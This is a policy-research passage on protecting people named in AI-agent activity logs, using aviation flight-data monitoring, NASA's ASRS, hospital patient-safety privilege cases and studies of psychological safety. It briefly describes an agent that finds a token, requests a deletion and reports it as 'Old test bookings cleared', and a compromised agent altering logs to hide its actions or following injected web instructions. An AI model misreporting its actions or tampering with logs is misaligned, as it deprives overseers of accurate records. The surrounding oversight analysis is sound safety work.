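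### A row without a name

Pseudonyms also fail when the rest of the record is too precise. Suppose an analyst's table contains this row: P-7f3a, 6 May, 14:03:40, repository "box-office", approved a deletion after 4 seconds. A repository is the shared folder for a project's code, with a history of who changed what and when. The history of box-office shows one change at 14:03 on 6 May, by r.kemp, and none by anyone else that afternoon. Any engineer at the firm can read that history and match P-7f3a to r.kemp.

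The inference isn't certain, since a colleague could have run an agent there without saving a change, but a suspicious manager will probably accept it. He can then link Kemp to every other row labeled P-7f3a. The history also suggests that she was busy with other work when the approval screen appeared, which the agent's log didn't record.

The ticket seller could make the row less precise and show it only as part of a group of at least ten people. The table's last column gives a safety question that no one could then answer from the less precise version.

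| Detail | Original row | Coarser version | Question it can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 May, 14:03:40 | Week of 4 May | Did the deletions begin after Tuesday's change to the approval screen? |
| Place | box-office | Any repository | Which project contains the token? |
| Person | P-7f3a | One of at least ten people | Did the same person run into this repeatedly? |
| Approval | 4 seconds | Under 10 seconds | Was there time to read the command? |

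Some of the loss is avoidable. The firm can record times from the start of the session, so that the approval comes at 90 seconds rather than at 14:03:40. An analyst would still see that the agent failed to log in, found a token and asked to delete, in that order and within a minute and a half, but not whether the database was having trouble that afternoon or a second agent was working on it at the same time. The firm could also report the token separately, as a fault in box-office with no person or time attached, which would be enough for someone to remove it.

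The minimum group of ten is harder for a small firm to meet. At the incident rate assumed earlier, about 18% of operators would have at least one incident in 200 sessions, so a firm would need about 55 operators before it could expect ten of them to have had one. A firm with fifteen engineers could expect about three, so its incident count would stay hidden. If incidents had ten equally common causes, the firm would need about 500 operators for an analyst to see each cause separately. A rule that protects people in rare categories also hides rare hazards, which are often the ones that matter most in safety work.

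Pustozerova and colleagues recognise this trade-off in reports that firms share with each other. They suggest replacing narrative text with categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. Categories that are too narrow would either identify someone or be withheld under the suppression rule.

Even a strict minimum group size can fail to protect individuals and small teams. Suppose the firm publishes two counts, three incidents among all fifteen engineers and two among the eleven who don't work on box-office. Both groups are larger than ten, but subtraction shows that the four people on box-office had one incident. To prevent this, the firm would have to withhold one of the counts. A group of ten also gives no protection if all its members did the same thing. If all ten approved deletions in under five seconds, the manager knows that Kemp, as a member of the group,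 did so too.

Outsiders can exploit the threshold as well. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file crafted reports and combine them with the published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. If a category's total is published only once it reaches ten reports, a rival could file nine invented ones and learn of the real one when the total appears.

Both they and Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy, which addresses some of this by adding random noise to each published figure, so that one person's presence makes little difference to the result. A smaller value of a parameter called epsilon means more noise and stronger protection. If each person counts at most once and epsilon is 0.5, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. That would barely change a provider's count of 100 affected users across its customers, but the ticket seller's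 count of three could come out as zero or six.

### When investigators need a name

Investigators want attribution, a reliable link between an action and whoever was behind it, and the people in the logs have good reason to want that link broken. But investigators often don't need a name. To explain Kemp's session, they need to know whether the agent was using her permissions or an identity of its own, which is information Pustozerova and colleagues ask for at each tool call. An entry such as "Operator P-7f3a, agent acting with the deployment token" is enough. To fix the access rules, the firm needs to know which role could reach the token, but not who held that role that day.

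A pseudonym isn't enough when the investigator has to interview somebody. The gatekeeper can forward a question, but an interview about what the screen looked like involves a follow-up for every answer, which is awkward to relay. In an office this size, the analyst will probably recognise the person by the second reply. For interviews, limiting how the answers can be used may protect Kemp better than trying to hide her identity.

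Security cases are harder still because an investigator may not know at first whether the person behind a session was an attacker, the victim of an account takeover, or an operator whose agent had followed malicious instructions on a web page. The trace could look much the same in all three cases. Waiting for proof of deliberate misuse before lifting the pseudonym may leave a stolen account open for days, but lifting it on every suspicion will identify many people who did nothing wrong, since an agent searching for credentials looks suspicious whoever started it.

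The firm could reduce the conflict by acting on the account before it identifies the person. A security officer can have P-7f3a's access suspended automatically, without learning the name, while an analyst reads the trace. Kemp would notice and probably call the help desk, which would then know whose access was suspended. But the suspension gives the firm a few hours to decide whether it has grounds for re-identification, and the access log would record who asked for the name.

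Permanent anonymity would protect everyone in the logs, including an operator who uses an agent to steal data. It would also leave Kemp unable to prove that a session was not hers. A reversible pseudonym avoids both problems but gives Kemp less privacy.

### Altered and missing records

All of this assumes that the log is complete and unaltered. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide its actions, and that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme may design an attack that doesn't show up in it. The firm should generally send records promptly to a store that neither the agent nor its operator can edit, and make later changes detectable. This also protects Kemp, because her manager can't secretly remove the line showing that the screen left out the server's name.

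If Kemp's name gets into a store that nobody can edit, the firm can't remove it, so the firm has to replace names with pseudonyms before it seals the record. It can later destroy the key that links the pseudonyms to names, which removes the easiest way to identify her and leaves the record intact.

Missing records are harder to interpret than altered ones. Agents often run across several machines whose clocks are out of sync and whose messages arrive late, so a step can appear out of order or not at all. Numbering the records would show that some are missing but not why. If lines 4 to 6 were missing from Kemp's session, the firm should check whether other sessions lost records in the same minutes before it asks whether she deleted hers.

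## Evidence from aviation and hospital programmes

Airlines already have much of what the ticket seller would have to build. Aircraft record how crews fly them, and airlines search those records for hazards under rules that limit action against the pilots. The industry calls this flight data monitoring, and the voluntary American version is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). Flight data monitoring is the closest precedent for agent telemetry because it collects data whether or not a pilot reports anything, and it covers uneventful flights too.

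### One fast descent

Suppose an airliner descends to land at 1,400 feet per minute when the airline's limit for that stage of the flight is 1,000. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how such an event becomes part of a trend.

Sensors send the aircraft's speed, height and other measurements to a quick access recorder, from which airlines can retrieve data more easily than from the crash-proof flight recorder. Some of these units store more than 2,000 measurements, most of them once a second. Mechanics remove the storage medium during an overnight stop, or the aircraft transmits the data. The data goes to a small office, usually within the airline's safety department, where software converts it into feet and knots and compares it with limits that the airline has chosen. The software flags a descent that exceeds a limit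 and grades it by the size of the excess.

The same software hides anything that could identify the crew. A monitoring team, with members from the airline and from the pilots' side, then checks whether the event was real. A faulty sensor can produce a false event, and an aircraft switching to a parallel runway can appear to have strayed off course.

If the team can't explain the descent, it turns to the gatekeeper, usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' union. The gatekeeper can look up the crew for a limited period, and nobody may contact an individual pilot without the gatekeeper's agreement. *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs*, published by the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, discusses a similar case. A flagged descent may look like poor flying, but often the crew was following an instruction from air traffic control. The recorder shows what the aircraft did,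 but only the crew can explain why, and the ticket seller has the same problem with Kemp's four seconds.

Analysts then combine the descent with thousands of others, for example by averaging the fastest descent below 2,000 feet for each airport and aircraft type. If every type comes down fast at one airport, the arrival procedure is probably the cause. If only one type does, the airline would look at that aircraft or its crews' training. The FAA says that such aggregates have been more useful for finding systemic causes than detailed data from a single flight. The airline needed the crew's identity only for one phone call, and it can measure whether a new procedure slows the descents without knowing who flew them.

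Aircraft data is less personal than an agent's log. It covers movements and settings, and a separate device records the pilots' voices, whereas line 1 of Kemp's log is in her own words. Airlines also know what a normal approach looks like because they can take limits from the manufacturer and their own procedures, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how long an engineer should spend on an approval screen.

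### What 14 CFR 13.401 promises

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, stops the FAA from using Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) data to punish the airlines and pilots it came from. The rule, published in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), says that "except for criminal or deliberate acts" the head of the agency will not use FOQA data "in an enforcement action against that operator or its employees". (The "operator" here is the airline; elsewhere in this report, it is the person supervising an agent.) The rule covers data from single flights as well as aggregates.

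The promise applies only to programmes that the FAA has approved. To get approval, an airline must submit a plan that covers which data it will collect and analyse, how it will correct hazards, and how it will give the FAA aggregate data and report each correction. The agency can withdraw approval if the airline doesn't fix a hazard revealed by its data, allows a pattern of violations to continue after a warning, or wilfully breaks the rules. Data collected before the withdrawal stays protected.

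The FAA had wanted to promise less, and its July 2000 draft ruled out punitive uses of the data but allowed "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, including a joint group of airline and pilot associations, and the industry had already said it would leave the programme unless it got a legal guarantee. Congress had also told the agency to protect the data. The FAA gave way, partly because it wanted information it could not get any other way.

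The rule's exception is somewhat unclear because the rule doesn't define "deliberate". A captain who descends fast at a controller's request is acting deliberately in the everyday sense, though presumably the FAA means a deliberate violation. Pilots might also overlook that the rule protects only the data, so the agency can still act on whatever its inspectors see for themselves, and it said it would use the aggregate trends to decide where to send them. That seems fair, and a regulator of AI agents could likewise use fleet-wide rates to choose which firms to inspect while leaving Kemp's trace alone.

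But 13.401 does not prevent an airline from disciplining the captain. The rule binds the regulator, and the limits on employers come largely from agreements with pilots' unions. American Airlines' *2023 Tentative Agreement* with its pilots includes a separate letter on the flight data recorder. The international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA) has a model contract, *Agreement Between Airlines and Pilot Associations*, which covers flight data and cockpit voice recordings and includes a section on how the airline handles them in relation to a crew member. The European Union makes monitoring compulsory for large airliners, and its aviation safety agency, EASA, advises airlines on drafting such agreements in *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding*.

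In its guidance, Uganda's aviation regulator tells airlines to give a clear and binding assurance that they will not disclose the identity of individuals found through the data (Uganda CAA, 2022). If the airline or a crew member believes that a pilot poses a continuing and unacceptable risk, the airline can make an exception by following a procedure that both sides agreed in advance. This exception is broader than the FAA's because it can cover a pilot who is honest but still dangerous. Agreeing the procedure in advance prevents a manager from inventing grounds for lifting someone's anonymity after working out who it is.

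Twelve American airlines had FOQA programmes when the rule came out. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 filing, counts 57, with four more awaiting approval. The FAA expects each to review its trends with the agency at least quarterly. The rule may not explain this growth, because the FAA predicted in 2001 that the whole industry would adopt monitoring within twenty years to save money as well as improve safety, and recorders have become more capable since. The objections do show that pilots and airlines cared enough about the promise to threaten to leave without it.

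### Reports that people choose to make

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) contains only what people choose to report. Its origin is a good argument for collecting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

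The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its analysts may phone a reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, so that only the reporter has proof of who sent it. An airline's gatekeeper can look up a crew for a while, but NASA keeps no record of who sent a report that a court or employer could demand.

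The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* regulation (14 CFR 91.25) bars the agency from using reports submitted to NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in enforcement. It excludes accidents and criminal offences. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the names still attached.

A separate policy covers violations that the FAA discovers in some other way, such as from radar. The agency can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person meets four conditions:

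- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the licence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the event, or of when they learned of it or should have.

The FAA waives the whole penalty for pilots who report their mistakes. This is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's theory would recommend, since radar often catches a pilot who flies at the wrong height even if the pilot doesn't report it. The FAA does this because radar can't record why the mistake happened, for example that two similar instructions confused the crew. Agent logs miss the same kind of information.

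The waiver also affects which reports arrive. A pilot who fears that a controller noticed their mistake has a strong reason to report it to NASA, while one who spots a badly drawn chart and breaks no rule gains nothing personally from reporting it. ASRS warns its users not to infer how common a problem is from how often people report it.

Pilots send most of the reports. Norman's 2023 article *Whether Report?* gives monthly averages for 2022 of 4,732 reports from pilots, 384 from air traffic controllers, 207 from maintenance staff and 160 from dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. After adjusting for the size of each group, Norman estimates that dispatchers under-report by about 32%, controllers by 50% and maintenance staff by 96%. These estimates need a baseline, presumably the pilots' reporting rate, and mechanics may see fewer reportable events than pilots do, although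 96% is a very large gap.

### Protection from the employer

Many US airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, through which employees report to the airline itself. A committee with one member each from the FAA, the airline and usually the employees' union decides by consensus whether to accept a report and how to respond. Acceptance normally leads to retraining or a change of procedure instead of a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. The FAA revised its guidance in 2020 to accept reports automatically and drop the deadline for submitting them.

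Norman surveyed about 400 American aviation workers and interviewed some of them at length. He found that the principles of just culture had not spread far beyond pilots and dispatchers. Maintenance staff and controllers told him almost unanimously that their programmes offered little help after a mistake, and that any response often was, or felt, punitive. His survey was open to anyone in the industry, so it may have attracted people with complaints. Norman is also a pilot who works for the pilots' union. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) cautions that culture surveys capture only the surface of an organisation at one moment.

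His explanation of the blame culture in maintenance applies directly to agents. Up to 30 technicians may work on an aircraft during a major overhaul, but one person signs it off as fit to fly. Engineers who approve an agent's work are in much the same position, since they put their names to work that may have taken the agent dozens of steps.

Every group complained that reports seemed to vanish without a response. Norman found that this bothered people much less where they thought the organisation was fair. One controller had started to "pull the tapes" and review events for himself before he reported them, because he didn't trust the committee to send him its findings. An engineer who can read her own trace could do the same. She would make fewer factual mistakes in her account, but she might also fit her memory to the log and leave out what she had believed at the time, which is what the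 firm needs from her.

European law limits employers directly. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires aviation workers to report specified safety events within 72 hours and sets up voluntary reporting for other events. Employers may not penalise the reporter, or anyone mentioned in the report, because of its contents. This would protect someone in Dan Abbott's position as well as someone in Ruth Kemp's. The exceptions are wilful misconduct and, roughly, serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Employers must consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules on just culture, and each country must name a body to which workers can complain.

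The protection restricts what an employer may do with the information in a report, but an employer that logs work automatically may have the same information from the log. If a firm covered by a similar law disciplined Kemp, it could claim that it had relied on line 5 and never looked at her account. An equivalent for AI agents would have to cover the log too, or specify what happens when the log and the report contain the same fact. National criminal law also still applies in Europe, so someone protected from their employer could still be prosecuted.

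Advocates of protected reporting often cite figures from a similar, earlier system in Denmark. A 2001 law required aviation professionals to report safety events, kept their reports confidential, and made it an offence to break that confidentiality. Reporters were immune from penalties if they reported within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. Naviair, the country's air traffic control service, received about 15 reports in the year before the new system began. According to the GAIN roadmap, it received 980 in the system's first year.

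The 65-fold increase in Danish reports is strong evidence that people had been keeping quiet, because it is too large to be explained by a year with unusually many incidents. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of immunity, because the law introduced immunity, confidentiality and a duty to report together. Controllers may also have begun to report minor events that nobody had thought worth writing down. A firm therefore can't tell from the Danish case whether a promise not to punish would work without a legal duty to report, or whether the duty alone would be enough.

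### What judges have decided

A rule that binds the FAA or an airline does not stop the family of someone killed in a crash from suing. AVweb's *FOQA* lists civil lawsuits, enforcement and public records requests among the uses of flight data that people in the industry fear. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps information from approved FOQA programmes out of public releases. A provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 49* puts action-programme reports, flight data and safety-management records under a common limit on disclosure. Both measures address public records requests, but neither settles what an airline must hand over during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other.

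American judges have disagreed about whether airlines can withhold pilots' safety reports in lawsuits. After an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the families of the dead sought reports that pilots had made through the airline's safety action programme. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for the reports, which allowed the airline to withhold them unless the families showed enough need. He thought pilots might stop reporting if lawyers could obtain their reports.

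Comair, a regional airline, made the same kind of argument after one of its aircraft took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and crashed, killing 49 people. In 2008, the federal court there refused to create a privilege. It reasoned that Congress had considered how far to protect voluntary safety information, and had restricted disclosure by the FAA without giving airlines a right to withhold the reports in court.

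Both are trial-court rulings, so neither binds other judges. The Cali decision rests on a prediction about how pilots would behave. Airlines still run action programmes after the Lexington ruling, so disclosure in one case evidently did not end them, though pilots may have become more guarded in their reports in ways nobody could measure. The reasoning in the Lexington ruling is more worrying for a firm that logs its agents. If a judge won't create a privilege for reports that pilots volunteered, telemetry that a company collects for its own purposes looks even harder to protect without a statute.

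### The hospital privilege

In 2005, Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which lets hospitals and other healthcare providers send reports and analyses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them and advises on improvements. Material that a provider prepares for this purpose and reports becomes "patient safety work product". In general, courts can't order the provider to produce it and disciplinary boards can't admit it as evidence. Exceptions include evidence of a crime, which a judge must first examine in private.

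The Act doesn't protect patients' medical records, billing records or other original documents, or anything the provider keeps separately from its safety system. If a nurse gives ten times the right dose, the patient's lawyers can still get the chart, but they may not be able to get the hospital's confidential analysis of why two vials looked alike. In the ticket seller's case, the same division would protect Kemp's account and the review team's discussion, but probably not the seven lines of the log.

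An employer also may not punish someone for making a good-faith report to the safety system. The rule bars retaliation only for the act of reporting, so a hospital that finds the tenfold dose in the chart can still discipline the nurse for the error.

The worst disputes have concerned documents that serve two purposes. In an Illinois case decided in 2012, the state's professional regulator demanded Walgreens' reports of medication errors by three pharmacists. Walgreens had created the reports for its patient safety organisation, and the appeals court held that the Act protected them. This was close to the clearest case for the privilege, because the regulator wanted to use safety records as evidence against particular people.

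Kentucky's Supreme Court took a narrower view of the federal privilege in 2014, in *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, a suit over a patient who died after spinal surgery. It held that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold the kind of incident report that state regulations required. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court softened its position and held that a hospital could keep material in its protected system if it also met its duties to the state. A judge could inspect the material if the hospital had not met those duties.

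Florida went further. Its voters had amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the hospital couldn't use the federal Act to withhold reports that state law required it to create or keep. The US health department had taken a similar position in its 2016 guidance, which doesn't treat records a provider makes to meet outside obligations as protected.

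A hospital that wants the privilege has to decide in advance which document satisfies the regulator and which is for the safety review. A firm with agent logs would face the same decision more often, because a single copy of its telemetry can be used for security, billing, compliance and safety. If the firm kept only that copy and called it a safety record, it would risk disputes like those in Kentucky and Florida.

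### How much harm hospitals recorded

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has measured how much harm hospitals' own systems miss. Its reviewers started from medical records rather than the reports that hospitals had received. The records covered 770 patients discharged in October 2018 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The reviewers identified 299 events in which care had harmed someone, then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each one. Those 299 events provide the kind of denominator that the Danish figures lack.

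The HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, is the latest of these studies. Few of the harm events in its sample led to improvements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* and a companion memo from the inspector general.

| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Reviewers found harm in the medical records | 299 |
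| Hospitals answered questions about the event | 266 |
| Hospitals had captured the event | 94 |
| Hospitals gave enough detail to show whether they had investigated | 48 |
| Hospitals had investigated | 17 |
| The investigation led to an improvement | 11 |

Hospitals had captured about 35% of the events and missed 49%. The inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. Hospitals were no more likely to have captured serious events than temporary ones, so they can't assume that their systems at least catch the most serious events.

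Fear of blame does not seem to explain most of the gap. For 46% of the missed events, staff did not think the event counted as harm, and for under a fifth, recording it was not standard practice. An earlier HHS OIG study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found a similar pattern. Administrators said that staff did not see 61% of all harm events in that sample as reportable, and did not report another 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind. Fear could have played a part in the 25%, though frightened staff may not have told administrators about it. A promise not to punish gives staff no reason to report an infection they consider unavoidable.

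The figures suggest improvement, since the 2012 study found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm, but the two studies measured detection differently. The earlier researchers asked for the incident reports themselves, while the later ones asked hospitals whether they had captured each event in an incident reporting system or through any other surveillance. A hospital that only added software to monitor patients would score better on the second measure, even if its staff were no more willing to report harm.

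Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety body in Massachusetts, has proposed a state pilot in acute care hospitals that would use software to search electronic records for harm in near real time. This is encouraging for agent telemetry, but people still have to define what the software should look for. The ticket seller's log recorded every step of Kemp's session, yet the agent described the result as "Old test bookings cleared."

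Compulsory reporting to outside bodies also performed badly. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (HHS OIG, 2025) describes 94 captured events, 15 of which hospitals were required to report to their state or to the federal health system. They reported five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. In one, surgery for dying intestinal tissue came five days late, and the hospital's staff could not say whether anyone had reported the event. The sample is small, and the failures were not all concealment, since some staff had misunderstood the reporting criteria.

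The memo's count of voluntary reports leaves out those sent to patient safety organisations, because the 2005 Act protects that information. Hospitals may therefore have shared more for learning than the seven voluntary reports that the inspector general found. One drawback of the privilege is that even a federal watchdog couldn't tell whether they had. A protected system for agent incidents would need to publish some measure of its performance, such as how many incidents it received and how many led to a fix.

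### From more reports to fewer accidents

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report. Suppose a service has 1,000 safety events a year and staff report about 5% of them, which gives 50 reports. A new policy then raises the share to 50%. The service would receive 300 reports if it became safer and had only 600 events, or 700 if it became more dangerous and had 1,400. Reports rise steeply in both cases, and judged by the number of reports, the policy would seem more successful if the service became more dangerous.

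Serious accidents are too rare for a single airline's record to show whether monitoring reduces them. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and an average of one serious accident per 5 million flights would expect one accident in ten years, or half of one if monitoring halved the risk. Its chance of an accident-free decade would be about 37% without monitoring and about 61% with it, so ten accident-free years would be weak evidence that its programme worked. Pooling data from many airlines would help, but airlines also acquired better terrain warnings, aircraft and training in the same period, which makes the effect of monitoring hard to isolate.

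In 2004 the FAA wrote that wide use of FOQA "could have significant potential" to reduce accident rates, and it repeated the phrase in its 2026 filing. After two decades, the agency still described the programme's central benefit as a possibility and gave no measured reduction alongside it. This doesn't prove that the programme had no effect, since agencies reuse text from earlier filings.

The better evidence for flight data monitoring concerns individual hazards. An airline can see fast descents at one airport, change the procedure and check whether they become less common, using data from every flight and not just the ones somebody reported. But the weather or the traffic may also have changed between the two periods. Firms that run AI agents could rule out such explanations more easily by testing changes at random, which is hard to do at an airport. The ticket seller could show the server's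 name on a randomly chosen half of its approval screens and compare how often engineers refused a dangerous command with and without it.

The protection is harder to transfer than the method. Pilots hold licences, so the FAA has a penalty to waive. Kemp has no licence, so a regulator's promise not to act against it wouldn't help her, and she fears her manager instead. Pilots' unions negotiate limits on managers and supply a trusted captain to act as gatekeeper. Most people who use AI agents have no such body, and they would not trust a gatekeeper appointed by their employer as much.

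Pilots are also a small, highly trained group who do similar work on a few types of aircraft, and who would die in the accidents the programmes aim to prevent. Agent operators include accountants, students and engineers with private accounts, and the person harmed is often somebody else. The mechanics in Norman's survey are probably a better guide to agent operators than pilots are. The mechanics work in the same industry as the pilots, and the same regulator's guidance covers their reporting programmes, yet they still expect to be blamed when something goes wrong with an aircraft they signed off.

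## Experiments and surveys on blame and workplace monitoring

The mechanics in Norman's survey expected blame, but a survey like his can't measure how many mistakes they kept quiet about because of it. Measuring that requires a count of mistakes that doesn't depend on people admitting them, like the one the inspector general's reviewers took from medical records.

### More errors in the better units

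Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight units in two teaching hospitals and expected the well-led ones to have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient or could have. The rate ranged across units from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 days of patient care. Edmondson also surveyed staff about their managers and colleagues, and 159 of 289 replied.

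Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher recorded error rates. The correlation was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. Ratings of how well colleagues got on and how well the unit performed had almost the same correlation with error rates.

The result held when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were, which matters because hospitals might send their sickest patients to their best units. Unpreventable drug reactions were unrelated to the ratings, which counts against the idea that investigators recorded more of everything in the better units. She concluded that staff in those units were more willing to talk about their errors.

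Her best evidence comes from comparing errors by how they came to light. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, too low to distinguish from chance, for errors that also showed up in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed each unit and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely followed the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager had made her feel "on trial".

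The study is small for how heavily people rely on it. With eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.05 to 0.95, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The survey question closest to blame, which asked whether mistakes in the unit were "held against you", had a correlation of only 0.44, too low to rule out chance. Edmondson accepts that her data can't separate errors made from errors detected. Open units may make fewer mistakes as well as admit more of them, but she calls that speculation.

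An activity log is more like the chart than the voluntary report. If the split in Edmondson's data is real, a harsh manager would have little effect on what the ticket seller can learn from lines 5 and 6 of Kemp's log, but much more on whether she tells anyone that she stopped reading approval screens. In the disclosure model, protecting her also brought the most benefit for that kind of admission.

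### Larger studies, messier results

Researchers now use the term psychological safety for what Edmondson described, the belief that one can admit a mistake or ask a question without suffering for it. Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues, in *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care* (2013), surveyed 658 nurses at four American hospitals three times, six months apart. The nurses listed their injuries at work, such as needlesticks, and said which ones they had reported to the hospital. The average share reported was 69% in the first survey, 60% in the second and 71% in the third.

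Nurses who felt safe with their supervisor went on to report a larger share of their injuries. Psychological safety in one survey correlated with reporting in the next, six months later, at 0.39 the first time and 0.49 the second, so it accounted for about 15% and then 24% of the variation in reporting. Reporting correlated only weakly with later psychological safety, at 0.15 and 0.09. So it's unlikely that the nurses felt safe mainly because they had reported something and nothing bad had followed.

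But the nurses recalled from memory both their injuries and whether they had reported them, so a nurse who forgot an unreported needlestick would seem to have reported a larger share of her injuries than she had. The nurses were also the ones injured. Reporting a needlestick may be embarrassing, but it doesn't require a nurse to explain why a patient was harmed.

In *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012) studied treatment errors in 54 nursing teams. Teams with more psychological safety reported more errors to their head nurse, while teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer. A low number of reported errors could therefore mean that a team is careful or that its members are afraid to report them.

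This ambiguity runs through the whole literature. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, found nine studies that compared psychological safety with observable outcomes, covering 17,926 people, most of them American nurses. Five showed a significant relationship, but not all in the same direction. In one sample of 318 hospital employees, more psychological safety went with fewer reported errors. The review reached "no clear conclusions". Some of the confusion comes from grouping outcomes as different as infections, falls and the restraint of psychiatric patients. The review also describes the link between psychological safety and reported errors in Leroy's study as negative, whereas Leroy and colleagues reported it as positive.

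One of the nine studies gave 78 staff of a radiation oncology department five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker, each closer to disaster than the last. According to Montgomery and colleagues, the closer a near miss came to causing harm, the more psychological safety affected whether people would report it. Physicians felt safest, but other staff used the reporting system more. If Kemp had refused the deletion and no harm had been done, she might have left it unreported simply because it didn't seem worth a form. Hospital staff in the inspector general's studies similarly didn't regard many harmful events as reportable.

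Surveys that ask directly about punishment find widespread fear of it. In the *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*, 76% of respondents expected discipline for anyone found making a mistake, and 40% thought people would keep quiet about a mistake with significant consequences if they believed nobody would notice. *Exploring facilitators and barriers to medication error reporting among healthcare professionals* describes focus groups in Qatar in which staff worried that reporting an error would count against them in their performance evaluations.

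*Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals*, a study of 291 health workers in Ethiopia, found that those who feared a legal penalty had about 0.3 times the odds of being frequent reporters. If half of the unafraid staff report often, that would mean about 24% of the fearful do, with a margin of error from 12% to 45%. People who thought that reports got no feedback were just as unlikely to report often. These results don't prove that fear reduced reporting, because people who neglect to fill in forms may give fear as a more respectable reason.

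In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe report a randomised trial at a global healthcare company. They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings and varied what the meetings were about. Psychological safety rose when the meetings focused on employees' psychological needs. This is good evidence that managers can make employees feel safer. Better records also depend on employees disclosing more when they feel safe, and the evidence for that is still mostly correlational.

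### Other people's mistakes

Experiments can test the second half more directly, though in artificial settings. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, asked more than 190 auditors at German firms to imagine finding an error in audit papers that a reviewer had already passed. The error suggested that the client's accounts were materially wrong, and there was still time to correct them. Some auditors read about an office that treated mistakes as something to learn from, and others read about one that expected people to get things right first time and blamed those who didn't. The error was either the auditor's own or a colleague's. It was either mechanical, such as a miscopied number, or conceptual, such as a misinterpreted test result.

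The auditors were more willing to report a colleague's error in an office with an open climate, but the climate made no significant difference to their willingness to report their own errors. The climate also made a difference only for mechanical errors.

This fits poorly with the usual argument that people hide their own mistakes when they fear punishment. Auditors may own up regardless, or they may say they would because saying so in an experiment carries no risk. In *Walking the Talk?*, Gold, Detzen and colleagues found that auditors said they were open to learning from errors but behaved defensively because they feared the repercussions. People who describe themselves as open may also overstate what they would confess.

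The result for colleagues' errors matters to the ticket seller because the token in the project file is a plain, checkable fault, and Dan Abbott's name is on the last change to that file. If Kemp reports the token, she is also reporting Abbott. If engineers resemble these auditors, a blame culture could deter her from making this kind of report, even though she would happily admit to her own four seconds.

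### Watching people work

Telemetry may also change people's behaviour because they are being watched, even if nobody ever blames them. König (2024) reviewed the research in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* and concluded that the overall effect on performance "appears neutral", although employers usually hope for an improvement. An earlier meta-analysis led by the management researcher Daniel Ravid pooled results from more than 23,000 people, including office workers, call-centre staff and police officers. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, it found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but every kind of monitoring tended to raise stress.

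König thinks that people try harder for a while and then go back to their old habits. Ravid points out that some people get around the software, for example by tapping a key now and then while reading a book at lunch.

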